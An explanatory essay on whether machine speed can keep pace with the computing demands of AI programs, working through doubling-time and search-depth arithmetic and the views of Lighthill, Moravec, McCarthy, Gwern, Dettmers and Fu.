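# Can computer speed keep up with the growing demands of AI programs?

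## The question and the arithmetic behind it

The more ambitious artificial intelligence (AI) programs have mostly needed more computing than earlier ones. Since the early 1970s, researchers have disagreed about how this affects progress in the field. Some hold that the needs of AI programs multiply faster than machines improve, so progress has to slow down. Others think faster machines drive progress, and still others think speed doesn't matter while nobody knows what to program. The argument began when a whole laboratory shared one mainframe, and it continues now that a single data center can hold the equivalent of more than a million specialised AI chips.

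People in this dispute easily misunderstand one another because "machine speed" and "programming requirements" each refer to several quantities that grow at different rates.

### Counting calculation

The resource that AI programs use to run calculations is usually called compute. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the word for the chips, software and infrastructure that AI systems need, and note that others use it for the number of calculations a processor can perform. Compute commonly means either the amount of calculation a program uses or the machines that supply it, and the context normally shows which is meant.

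Calculation is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A program requires some number of FLOP, and a machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on computing in AI, was the one that produced the language model Grok 4. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s would need nearly 16,000 years for that job. A hundred thousand such machines would need 58 days if they could share the work perfectly.

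Modern AI models use compute in both training and inference. In a training run, developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and inference compute is the number of operations each run takes. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They also report that developers have recently made substantial gains by letting finished models calculate for longer before they answer, so demand for compute can rise in either training or inference. AI programs of the 1970s mostly had no training stage in this sense. Programmers wrote the rules by hand, and nearly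 all the computation happened when somebody ran the program.

### Four things "machine speed" can mean

In the simplest sense, computer speed means the speed of one processor. According to Epoch AI, the GB300, a recent chip from the leading AI chip maker Nvidia, has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016. That figure is based on manufacturers' specification sheets, which give a chip's peak speed. A program's actual speed also depends on its software, the memory and the connections between chips.

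A faster chip may also cost more, so economists of computing prefer to measure price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses it in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip designed for computer graphics that also suits AI because it does many calculations at once.) The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch, so its speed per dollar is only about 37 times as high.

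Computing power per dollar can grow even when no single processor gets faster. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec pointed out that a million dollars would buy a thousand small computers, each somewhat less powerful than his laboratory's mainframe. Together they would have far more raw processing power than one large processor at the same price.

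Someone who wants to train one very large model cares about a third quantity, the capacity of the largest single installation. This is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) uses the engineering terms "scale-up" and "scale-out" for the two ways an installation can grow. Scale-up makes each computer in the cluster faster by giving it better chips or more of them, while scale-out adds more computers. Scale-out can continue as long as somebody pays for it, but it also increases communication delays and the energy bill.

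The last quantity is the total AI computing capacity in use worldwide. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports this total for January 2026. The estimate is based on chip sales, but not every chip sold is running, because some are waiting for a building and a power supply and older ones have been retired. Total capacity limits how many people can use AI and how many experiments researchers can run, but it can double without giving any single program more compute.

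The answer depends greatly on which of the four a writer means. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while performance per dollar has taken about 1.7 years to double. A writer who quotes only one of these numbers can make computers seem to be racing ahead or falling behind.

### Two things "requirements" can mean

The demands of an AI program can mean the operations a computer must run or the human work needed to write the program. The *Lighthill Report* (1973), a survey of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's Science Research Council, reported that making a computer use ordinary language, even about a very small body of knowledge, took "very large computer capacity and programming skill".

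Within limits, faster computers and better programming can substitute for each other. Moravec compared several ways of doing the same calculation. A program in interpreted Lisp, a convenient language that the machine translates as it runs, needed 10 to 100 times as many computers as one in hand-written machine code. A purpose-built circuit would have needed far less hardware. But the Lisp program was the easiest to produce, and Moravec's rule was that the more efficiently a design runs, the longer it takes to create. A faster machine therefore saves human work, because programmers can use less efficient methods.

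Modern AI development also mixes compute and labour, in proportions that vary by stage. Bengio and colleagues describe the first stage of training as needing a lot of compute and data. Collecting and cleaning the data beforehand can take a lot of labour, and refining the model afterwards takes a moderate amount of compute and a great deal of labour. Developers now make the same exchange Moravec described when they use artificially generated data to reduce some of that labour.

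The exchange has limits, however, if an idea is missing. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, though he allowed that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted. Missing ideas have no unit comparable to the FLOP, which counts operations, so the arithmetic that follows applies only to operations. Any claim that the human work also multiplies needs a different kind of evidence.

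### Doubling times

A quantity grows geometrically, or exponentially, if it grows by the same factor in every period. Call the yearly factor g. After t years the quantity is g^t times its starting size. The doubling time T is the value of t at which g^t equals 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. If something grows fivefold each year, then ln 5 is about 1.609 and T is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives exactly this pair of figures for the training compute of leading language models since 2020. To go the other way, g = 2^(1/T), with T in years. A doubling every six months means a factor of 4 each year, and a doubling every two years means a factor of about 1.41, which is growth of 41 percent.

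The formula is useful for old sources because they use many different units. Moravec wrote that the price of an electronic function fell by a factor of ten every five years. At that rate, what a dollar buys doubled every year and a half, and we can compare that with a modern figure without converting his units into FLOP.

Here is an example with invented round numbers. The number of operations that the most ambitious programs need doubles every six months, while machine speed doubles every two years. At the start, the machines are just fast enough.

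| Years from the start | Operations demanded | Machine speed | Gap (demand ÷ speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 2.8 | 23 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 64 |

In four years, demand doubles eight times and reaches 256 times its initial level. Computer speed doubles twice, so the machines are 4 times faster. The gap is 256 / 4 = 64. If the most ambitious program took one day to run at the start, its successor four years later takes 64 days on the newer machine. These rates are invented but plausible. Epoch AI found in 2022 that training compute had been doubling about every six months since deep learning (the method behind today's models) took hold, compared with roughly every 20 months before.

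The gap is itself a geometrically growing quantity, with a doubling time that depends on the other two:

1 / T(gap) = 1 / T(demand) − 1 / T(machines)

In doublings per month, the gap grows at a rate of 1/6 − 1/24 = 1/8, so it doubles every eight months. Even if computers had started out a thousand times faster than anyone needed, that surplus would be gone in less than seven years, because a thousand is about ten doublings.

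A laboratory could close the 64-fold gap without faster machines. It could buy 64 times as many machines, if the work divides cleanly among them, or let its programs run for longer. Its researchers could also improve algorithmic efficiency by finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. The gains from these approaches multiply, so eight times as many machines and methods that need an eighth of the operations would together close the gap. Epoch AI attributes the growth of training compute in the 2020s to a combination of more chips in parallel, longer training and better chips.

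Whether computer speed keeps up with demand depends on which of the four meanings of speed is used. If the two-year doubling in the example refers to price-performance, and the largest buyer's budget doubles every eight months, then the capacity of the largest installation doubles every six months (1/24 + 1/8 = 1/6), exactly matching demand. An observer who measures computing per dollar sees a 64-fold gap after four years, while one who measures the largest data center sees none. Both are correct, and they will disagree about the future only to the extent that they disagree about how long budgets can keep doubling.

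### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument that progress must slow runs like this:

1. The operations that AI programs need, if they are to go on advancing at the accustomed pace, grow geometrically.
2. Machines improve more slowly, that is, with a longer doubling time.
3. Nothing else fills the gap.

Therefore progress in AI slows.

Premise 1 is about growth over time, but requirements grow because researchers attempt harder problems. Lighthill warned of the combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities a program must examine multiply as its problem gets larger. Converting that growth with problem size into growth per year requires an assumption about how quickly researchers intend to move on to larger problems.

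If progress has to wait for faster machines, it may settle at a slower pace rather than keep slowing. Suppose that in the invented example each step forward doubles the operations needed, and that researchers have been taking two steps a year. If they must now wait for machines that double in speed every two years, they take one step every two years, a steady quarter of their former pace. With machines improving at that rate, progress would keep slowing only if each step multiplied the requirement by more than the last. If the first step doubled it, the second multiplied it by four and the third by eight, the waits would be two, four and six years. The premises therefore support a slower pace, but a standstill would require either that machines stop improving or that these multiples keep growing without end.

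The main views divide over the premises as follows.

- Lighthill in effect accepts all three for general-purpose methods, since in his account of theorem-proving programs the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancels whatever faster computers gain.
- Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, accept a modern version of the first two premises and a softened third, on which better hardware and algorithms help but probably do not make up the whole difference.
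- Moravec rejects the first premise, because he treats the requirement for human-level intelligence as a fixed target, about a million times the power of a typical computer of 1976, which improving machines must sooner or later reach.
- McCarthy, in his *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), rejects the first premise on other grounds, namely that AI programs fall short because they cannot express enough of what people know, and not because they run too slowly.

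## The view that requirements outrun machines

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and wanted an outsider's opinion of the field. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid dynamics, who had no previous acquaintance with AI. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council was the main funder of scientific research at British universities and wanted help deciding which AI work to support. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers. He reported that most of them admitted to being disappointed with what the field had achieved in 25 years.

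Lighthill singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointment. He was thinking of programs that organise themselves around a large store of knowledge, where the number of ways to group the items grows explosively as the store gets larger. Suppose a program knows n facts and has to find the set that solves a problem. There are 2^n possible sets, which is about a thousand for 10 facts, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore handle about ten more facts in the same time, whether the slower one could handle 20 or 200.

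Lighthill saw the effect in several kinds of work. Theorem proving had disappointed those who thought in the 1950s and early 1960s that mathematical logic offered general procedures for it. Speech programs that improved as they heard more speakers looked feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Robots needed a discouraging amount of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. Limited computer power was also one reason their designers kept them to chessboards and table tops with coloured blocks.

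Some programs did work well, and Lighthill's explanation of their success makes his case harder to answer. They relied on heuristics, by which he meant stored human experience of the type of problem at hand. A program searching for a route to a goal, for example, needed a person's estimate of how close each intermediate point was to the goal. He praised DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and credited its success to the detailed chemical knowledge its designers had built in. On this account, researchers can escape the explosion only by doing a lot of human work for each new subject, and a faster machine doesn't reduce that work.

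Lighthill's report led to a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and at the funding council that lasted almost a decade, according to an overview published with the report's online copy. Recovery began with a meeting in September 1982 that led to AI research within the Alvey Programme, a government-backed computing initiative. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) likewise describes a field blighted since 1973, and adds that Lighthill thought real benefits were at least 25 years away.

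It is hard to say how much of this damage the combinatorial argument did. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, traces Lighthill's criticisms to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also found that the council had steered him before he began, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concerns about costs. Lighthill's verdicts fit this reading. The combinatorial explosion hampered both theorem proving, which he classed as automation and therefore as work he supported, and the robot-building research he criticized most, so it can't have been his reason for treating the two so differently.

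Thirteen years later Jacob Schwartz, of New York University, returned to the subject in the technical report *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1986). In his reply, *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy attributed to Schwartz the presumption that the combinatorial explosion is the main limit on AI programs. He also understood Schwartz to be recommending that researchers pick sharply defined problems out of AI's confused goals and find mathematical solutions to them. McCarthy's example of the ideal was Nim, a game in which players take objects from piles. A program can find the winning move with a short calculation on the sizes of the piles, so it doesn't need to search. This approach would be appropriate if the combinatorial explosion were the main limit, but McCarthy disagreed that it was.

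### What a faster machine buys in a search

Most games have no formula like Nim's, and a program has to look ahead. Suppose it looks d moves deep, counting each player's turn as one move, and there are b choices at every turn. It then has to examine b × b × b and so on, d times over, or b^d final positions. If the machine can examine N positions in the time allowed, the depth it reaches is the value of d at which b^d equals N. Taking logarithms gives

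d = log N / log b

Now double the machine's speed. Since log(2N) = log N + log 2, the depth increases by

log 2 / log b = 1 / log2(b)

where log2(b) is the power to which one has to raise 2 to get b. The depth the machine had already reached doesn't appear in the result. A doubling adds the same fraction of a level to a search 3 moves deep as to one 30 moves deep.

In chess, b is about 35. Since log2(35) is about 5.13, each extra level takes about 5.13 doublings of speed, or just over ten years if speed doubles every two years. A laboratory could instead buy 35 machines in place of one, assuming that the work divides perfectly among them. Two extra levels would require 1,225 machines.

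Chess is also a mild case. A program that reasons from general knowledge might have a thousand facts or rules it could apply at each step. Then log2(b) is about 10, and the wait for one extra step of reasoning is 20 years. If a problem needs a chain of reasoning five steps longer than today's machines can search, hardware would take a century to become fast enough. This is the difficulty Lighthill had in mind for large knowledge bases, and it explains why someone could see computers improving very quickly and still expect little from them.

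The chess program gains a level every ten years as long as machines keep doubling in speed every two years. This progress is slow but steady, as in the earlier example where each step doubled the requirement.

### Alpha-beta pruning

The calculation above assumes that the program examines every position, which no good chess program does. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip most of them. McCarthy had the idea in 1956 but mixed it up with another one. Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT clarified it in about 1960 but didn't publish it. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Brudno discovered it independently and was the first to publish it, in 1963. McCarthy's *Notes* describe the method as follows.

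The program analyses each position using two numbers, α and β. α is the score that the player to move can already secure by choosing differently earlier in the game, and β is the score to which the opponent can already hold that player by doing the same. Once the program has established that the position's value lies outside the range from α to β, it can stop analysing, because one of the players would never let the game reach that position.

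Suppose White's program has fully analysed one move, A, which guarantees a score of at least 3. It then starts on a second move, B, and finds that Black's first reply holds White to a score of 1. Black may have an even stronger reply, but A is already better than B. The program therefore drops B without examining Black's other 34 replies, and its final choice is as good as if it had examined everything.

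How much alpha-beta pruning reduces the work depends on the order in which it tries moves. If it always tries the best move first, it has to consider all 35 options for one player but only a single good reply for the other. Two levels of search then multiply the work by about 35 rather than 1,225. Over the whole search, the number of positions falls from b^d to about its square root, b^(d/2).

| Levels searched | Positions in a full search | Square root (best case for alpha-beta, within a factor of two) |
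|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 35 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1,225 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 43,000 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 1.5 million |

A program that orders its moves perfectly behaves as though each turn offered √35 choices, or about 5.9. The earlier formula gives log2(5.9), or about 2.6 doublings per level, so the wait falls from ten years to about five. Real programs fall somewhere in between, since a program that always knew the best move wouldn't need to search. Programmers get closer to the ideal with techniques such as the killer heuristic, which first tries moves that have already succeeded in parallel positions.

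In the table, a machine that can examine about 1.5 million positions per move gets four levels deep with a full search and up to eight with alpha-beta. Gaining those four extra levels from faster machines alone would take about forty years, at ten years per level. But a laboratory can make this gain only once. Afterwards the requirement still multiplies by about six with every level, rather than by 35, so someone who believes that requirements outrun machines can accept the benefit of alpha-beta and only has to lower the growth rate they assume.

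### Worst cases and useful answers

A chess program, though, only has to play better than its opponent, not see to the end of the game. The combinatorial explosion remained, but it didn't prevent strong play. McCarthy mentions that by 1987 the program Hitech, which combined a lot of brute force with extensive chess knowledge, had won the Pennsylvania championship against human players.

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, develops this point into a general reply. Gwern mainly responds to the writer Ramez Naam, who used computational chemistry as his example. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than when that field started in the 1950s, yet the problems are still hard, because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, it grows with the square of the size. Naam suggested that designing intelligence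 might be similar. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as that team, which is about 70 percent of the AI's own level. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

In Gwern's reconstruction of the broader argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The best agent will therefore solve cases only slightly larger than its rivals can, earn only slightly more by doing so, and make little difference to the world in the long run. Gwern accepts the logic but considers each step questionable or false.

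Complexity theorists often prove results about finding exact answers in the worst possible cases, but people usually want something easier. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 different round trips, and the number grows rapidly as cities are added. Yet researchers have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length, a gap too small to matter to a delivery company. People can also change the problem, as when a warehouse owner paints lines on the floor to guide robots that navigate poorly.

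I think this refutes the claim that an exponential worst case makes a task hopeless. It helps less when only an exact answer is useful, as with a proof, which fails if any step is wrong. For those tasks, the program needs good guidance about where to search.

Gwern also points out that complexity theory leaves out constant factors, meaning how fast a particular machine and program complete each step. Careful code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, and two agents that face the same growth in difficulty can still differ greatly in what they achieve. The benefit depends on the problem. Where the work grows with the square of the size, a thousandfold speedup lets a program handle problems about 32 times larger. The same speedup adds just under two levels to the full chess search, and it lets a program that tries every set of facts handle ten more facts. Constant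 factors are therefore a rather weak reply to the kind of explosion that Lighthill described.

I think the point about rewards is the most important, because it applies however steeply the demand for computation rises. In a contest, a small advantage can largely determine the outcome. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating, about 2882, with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time. A trader who beats the market by one percent a year can become extremely rich. So even if each extra level of search takes 35 times as much computation as the last, someone may still have good reason to pay for it.

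Lighthill's remaining claim is that good heuristics have to come from people. The Go program AlphaGo is evidence against it. Go has far too many possible continuations for a program to examine, and AlphaGo narrowed them down with a neural network that had learned to predict good moves. Gwern notes that small improvements in those predictions changed the program's ranking. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Such programs need less search because they have done an enormous amount of calculation in training. The old argument then becomes a question about how much training each further improvement requires.

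### The argument applied to deep learning

Tim Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let large models run on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that "linear progress needs exponential resources", meaning that each equal step of improvement requires a larger multiple of the original effort. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can.) One reason he gives is that resources take up physical space and interfere with each other as they accumulate. The other is that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones, so each adds less.

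We can write this in the same form as the chess calculation. If each step of progress multiplies the computing required by k, then P steps require k^P, and the progress that an amount of computing C will buy is

P = log C / log k

with P in place of depth and k in place of the number of choices. As long as the computing that a dollar buys keeps doubling, a constant budget produces steady progress. According to Dettmers this is how AI used to advance, with the geometric growth of GPUs cancelling the geometric growth of requirements. If the hardware stops improving, the budget itself has to grow by a factor of k for every step. To take invented numbers, if k is 10 and a training run costs $100 million today, a run four steps further on costs a trillion dollars. Dettmers doesn't deny that larger models are better. He thinks that the bill is about to become unpayable, and at the end of 2025 he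 gave scaling one or perhaps two more years.

The argument therefore depends on Dettmers's claim that GPUs will no longer improve in any way that matters. He reasons that a chip has to move data as well as calculate. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic, but they do much less to reduce the time and energy needed to fetch numbers from memory, which increase with distance. He points to caches, the small stores of fast memory on a chip. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest but are slower because they are further from the part that calculates. Most of a modern chip's area goes to memory. A manufacturer could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip, but they would sit idle because the memory couldn't supply them with data.

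Dettmers thinks that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once. He lists faster memory, special circuits for the arithmetic that neural networks use, and shorter number formats. A chip does more calculations per second if each number takes up 16 bits rather than 32. Manufacturers then went to 8 bits and later to 4, but they can't keep halving for much longer. He expects improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

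The date of the peak is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that performance per dollar has doubled about every 1.7 years. Dettmers can answer that one-off features produced the recent part of that growth. But a series of one-off improvements can look just like a steady trend for a long time. Dettmers has real expertise here, since he researched which short number formats work best, but his view that the series has ended is still a forecast that engineers won't think of another feature.

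His general law has weaker support. He refers to studies of many fields without naming any, and his main example is particle physics, where experiments have become enormously expensive and have mostly ruled theories out. He could make a better case from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that link a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Even there, "linear" depends on the choice of scale. Equal reductions in a model's error needn't make it more useful by equal amounts, and Gwern's point about rewards applies again. If the next reduction makes a model useful for work that it couldn't do before, it may be worth a tenfold increase in cost.

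The title also makes a broader claim than the hardware argument could support. Dettmers counts physical work as part of AGI, and he thinks robots will have limited impact because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. Someone could accept his whole argument about chips and still disagree with him about robots. He does consider AI useful. In a post the following month, he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 percent of code and text, and mentioned that AI had produced more than 95 percent of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

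Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU programs at the company Together AI, published a reply within a week. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu thinks developers are wasting most of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs, such as the one for the language model DeepSeek-V3, often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed. When finished models run, the figure is often below 10 percent. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported that Elon Musk's company xAI was getting only about 11 percent out of its roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs in training. Fu also argues that existing models give an outdated impression because developers trained them on older hardware. When he wrote, it was not yet clear what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips could do.

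These are good reasons to doubt that a wall was imminent in December 2025, but weaker reasons to think there is no wall. Raising utilisation from 20 percent to 100 would multiply useful computing by five. The training compute of leading language models has been growing fivefold every year, so that gain would cover about one year of growth. Starting from xAI's 11 percent, it would cover about 16 months. Developers can't reach 100 percent in practice, and part of the shortfall may be the problem Dettmers describes, since a chip waiting for data from memory counts as underused.

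Fu and Dettmers debated their essays in January 2026. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) lists usefulness and wide adoption among the points they agreed on. They are also closer on hardware than their essays' titles suggest. Fu expects large gains from training models with 4-bit numbers, and Dettmers puts the same format last on his list of features that manufacturers can add only once. Both can be right if models have yet to benefit from the format and nothing comparable follows it.

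## The view that faster machines carry AI forward

Dettmers expects progress to slow because he thinks hardware has stopped improving in ways that matter. Fifty years earlier Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford, tied AI's progress just as closely to hardware, which made him optimistic. He worked on the Stanford Cart, a camera on bicycle wheels that a computer steered. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Moravec, the cart moved one metre at a time, stopping for 10 to 15 minutes before each move while the computer processed the camera's images.

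In his 1976 essay, Moravec argued that intelligence can't be very hard to build, since evolution had produced it more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans had little more than a simple net of nerves, yet in a Jacques Cousteau film an octopus works out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. Crows and ravens are also clever, and they rely on brain areas that mammals don't have. Moravec wrote that the animals closest to humans in intelligence all have nervous systems of about a hundred billion neurons.

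Moravec compared AI to flight. With enough engine power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the wings afterwards by experiment. AI researchers had hardly any computing power. Brute-force solutions to most of their problems existed, but no machine could run them, so researchers spent their time seeking methods that needed less computation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". He blamed this distortion for much of the field's disappointing progress. A note from the Foresight Institute (2009) makes the same complaint about later decades, when researchers favoured algorithms that ran quickly on the computers they had and optimised them before they had any that worked.

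### A million times too weak

Moravec measured the shortfall by comparing his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe with human eyesight. He counted simple operations on a whole image, such as bringing out fine detail by subtracting the average brightness around each point.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he took the image to have a million pixels. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, which suggested a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images a second. Human vision therefore performs about 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 simple operations on million-pixel images every second.

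The PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, which is about a sixteenth of a million. A million-pixel image would take it 160 seconds. The shortfall was

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

Moravec then divided by ten, because a computer needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the result to 100,000. He had to assume that the deeper layers of the visual system do as much calculation as the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood the retina much better than the rest.

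For the whole brain, Moravec used a separate method, treating each neuron as a switch that can change a thousand times a second. He counted each change as one bit of information, so 40 billion neurons give 40 trillion bits a second. By a similar count of the states it could reach, the PDP-10 could process at most about 10 million bits a second. Moravec called the difference a factor of about a million, though his figures give four million. A researcher who shared the machine and worked in an interpreted language might have only a thousandth of its power.

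He expected this gap to close in about ten years. Computing would become 100 times cheaper in the first five years and 10 times cheaper in the next five, so a million dollars would buy a million PDP-10s' worth of power by 1986. That didn't happen, partly because he started from the wrong price. In 1976 he thought $1,000 already bought a machine only somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10, counting just the processor and memory. By his later figures, a $1,000 computer reached that level in 1990.

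### The estimate grows

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed how his expectations had changed.

| Date of the estimate | Operations per second to match the brain | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips in about ten years, given an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

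The supposedly fixed target rose a hundredfold in about 24 years, doubling about every three and a half years. Computing per dollar doubled every one to two years over the same period, so machines were still catching up, but more slowly than any single forecast implied.

The last row comes from a calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), which measures computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, which accounts for the tenfold difference between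 the last two rows.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

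The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS. Moravec didn't expect anyone to use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected to happen in the 2020s.

### The long stall

Computers improved greatly between 1960 and 1990 while AI improved little, which is a problem for the view that faster machines drive AI. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, called this period the long stall and argued that AI programs hadn't been getting the faster machines. In the mid-1960s, military money gave AI researchers access to computers that cost $10 million. They had to use $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade.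 The price of a typical AI computer fell a thousandfold, about as fast as computing became cheaper, so each program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect. The improvement in hardware had instead given many more researchers a computer each.

Computing power per AI program began to rise after 1990 and reached about 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years computers began to read printed text and recognise speech reliably, and robot vehicles made long road trips.

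Because of the stall, the programs of 1990 had hardly more speed than those of 1960, so three decades of slow progress are weak evidence that speed doesn't help. The stall doesn't show that more speed would have helped, and for that Moravec relied on chess. Chess was the main public exception to the stall, because its prestige led computer companies to lend their best machines. The rating of the best chess programs rose from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. In a full search with 35 choices per turn, that increase adds only four or five levels, or about nine with perfect alpha-beta pruning. The combinatorial explosion was as severe as Lighthill feared, but those few levels still took chess programs most of the way from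 beginner to champion.

Chess also attracted talented programmers and chip designers, and it suits search unusually well, so progress in chess doesn't show what faster machines would have done for problems such as language. Japan's Fifth Generation project counts against the view that faster machines carry AI forward. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch pointed out to Moravec that its organisers had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, and that the project achieved little.

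### Hanson's challenge

Duch's comment was part of a published discussion of Moravec's 1998 paper. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer determines the pace of AI progress. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a funding agency could speed it up by firing nearly all researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the best machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show that the best machines had also stopped getting faster. Hanson thought some researchers had used the massively parallel Connection Machine before 1990.

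Moravec had tried the Connection Machine, which linked thousands of tiny processors in a grid. Communication between them was so slow that his robot program never got more than about 40 MIPS out of 4,096 processors, while the workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS. Real supercomputers went to weapons laboratories and codebreakers, and AI researchers could never afford them. McCarthy and others had also taught generations of students that they didn't need such power.

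As for firing people, Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of the laboratories would multiply each one's computing power by 100, a lead of about seven years if power doubles every year. He added that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, the surviving laboratories would still have ten times the power they started with.

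Moravec then built a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The machines have to become a million times more powerful, which takes 20 doublings.

| Researchers kept | Computing power for each | Year in which the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 |
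| 125 | 8× | 17 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 |

(He redistributed only the money for hardware. Spending the saved salaries on computers as well would bring the later rows forward by about another year.)

Firing 99 percent of the researchers would gain six years, but the remaining ten would have to make every necessary discovery in 14 years. Moravec didn't believe they could. He saw AI research as trial and error, in which luck matters and more people means more chances of success. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, but claimed that computer power set the pace "under current circumstances".

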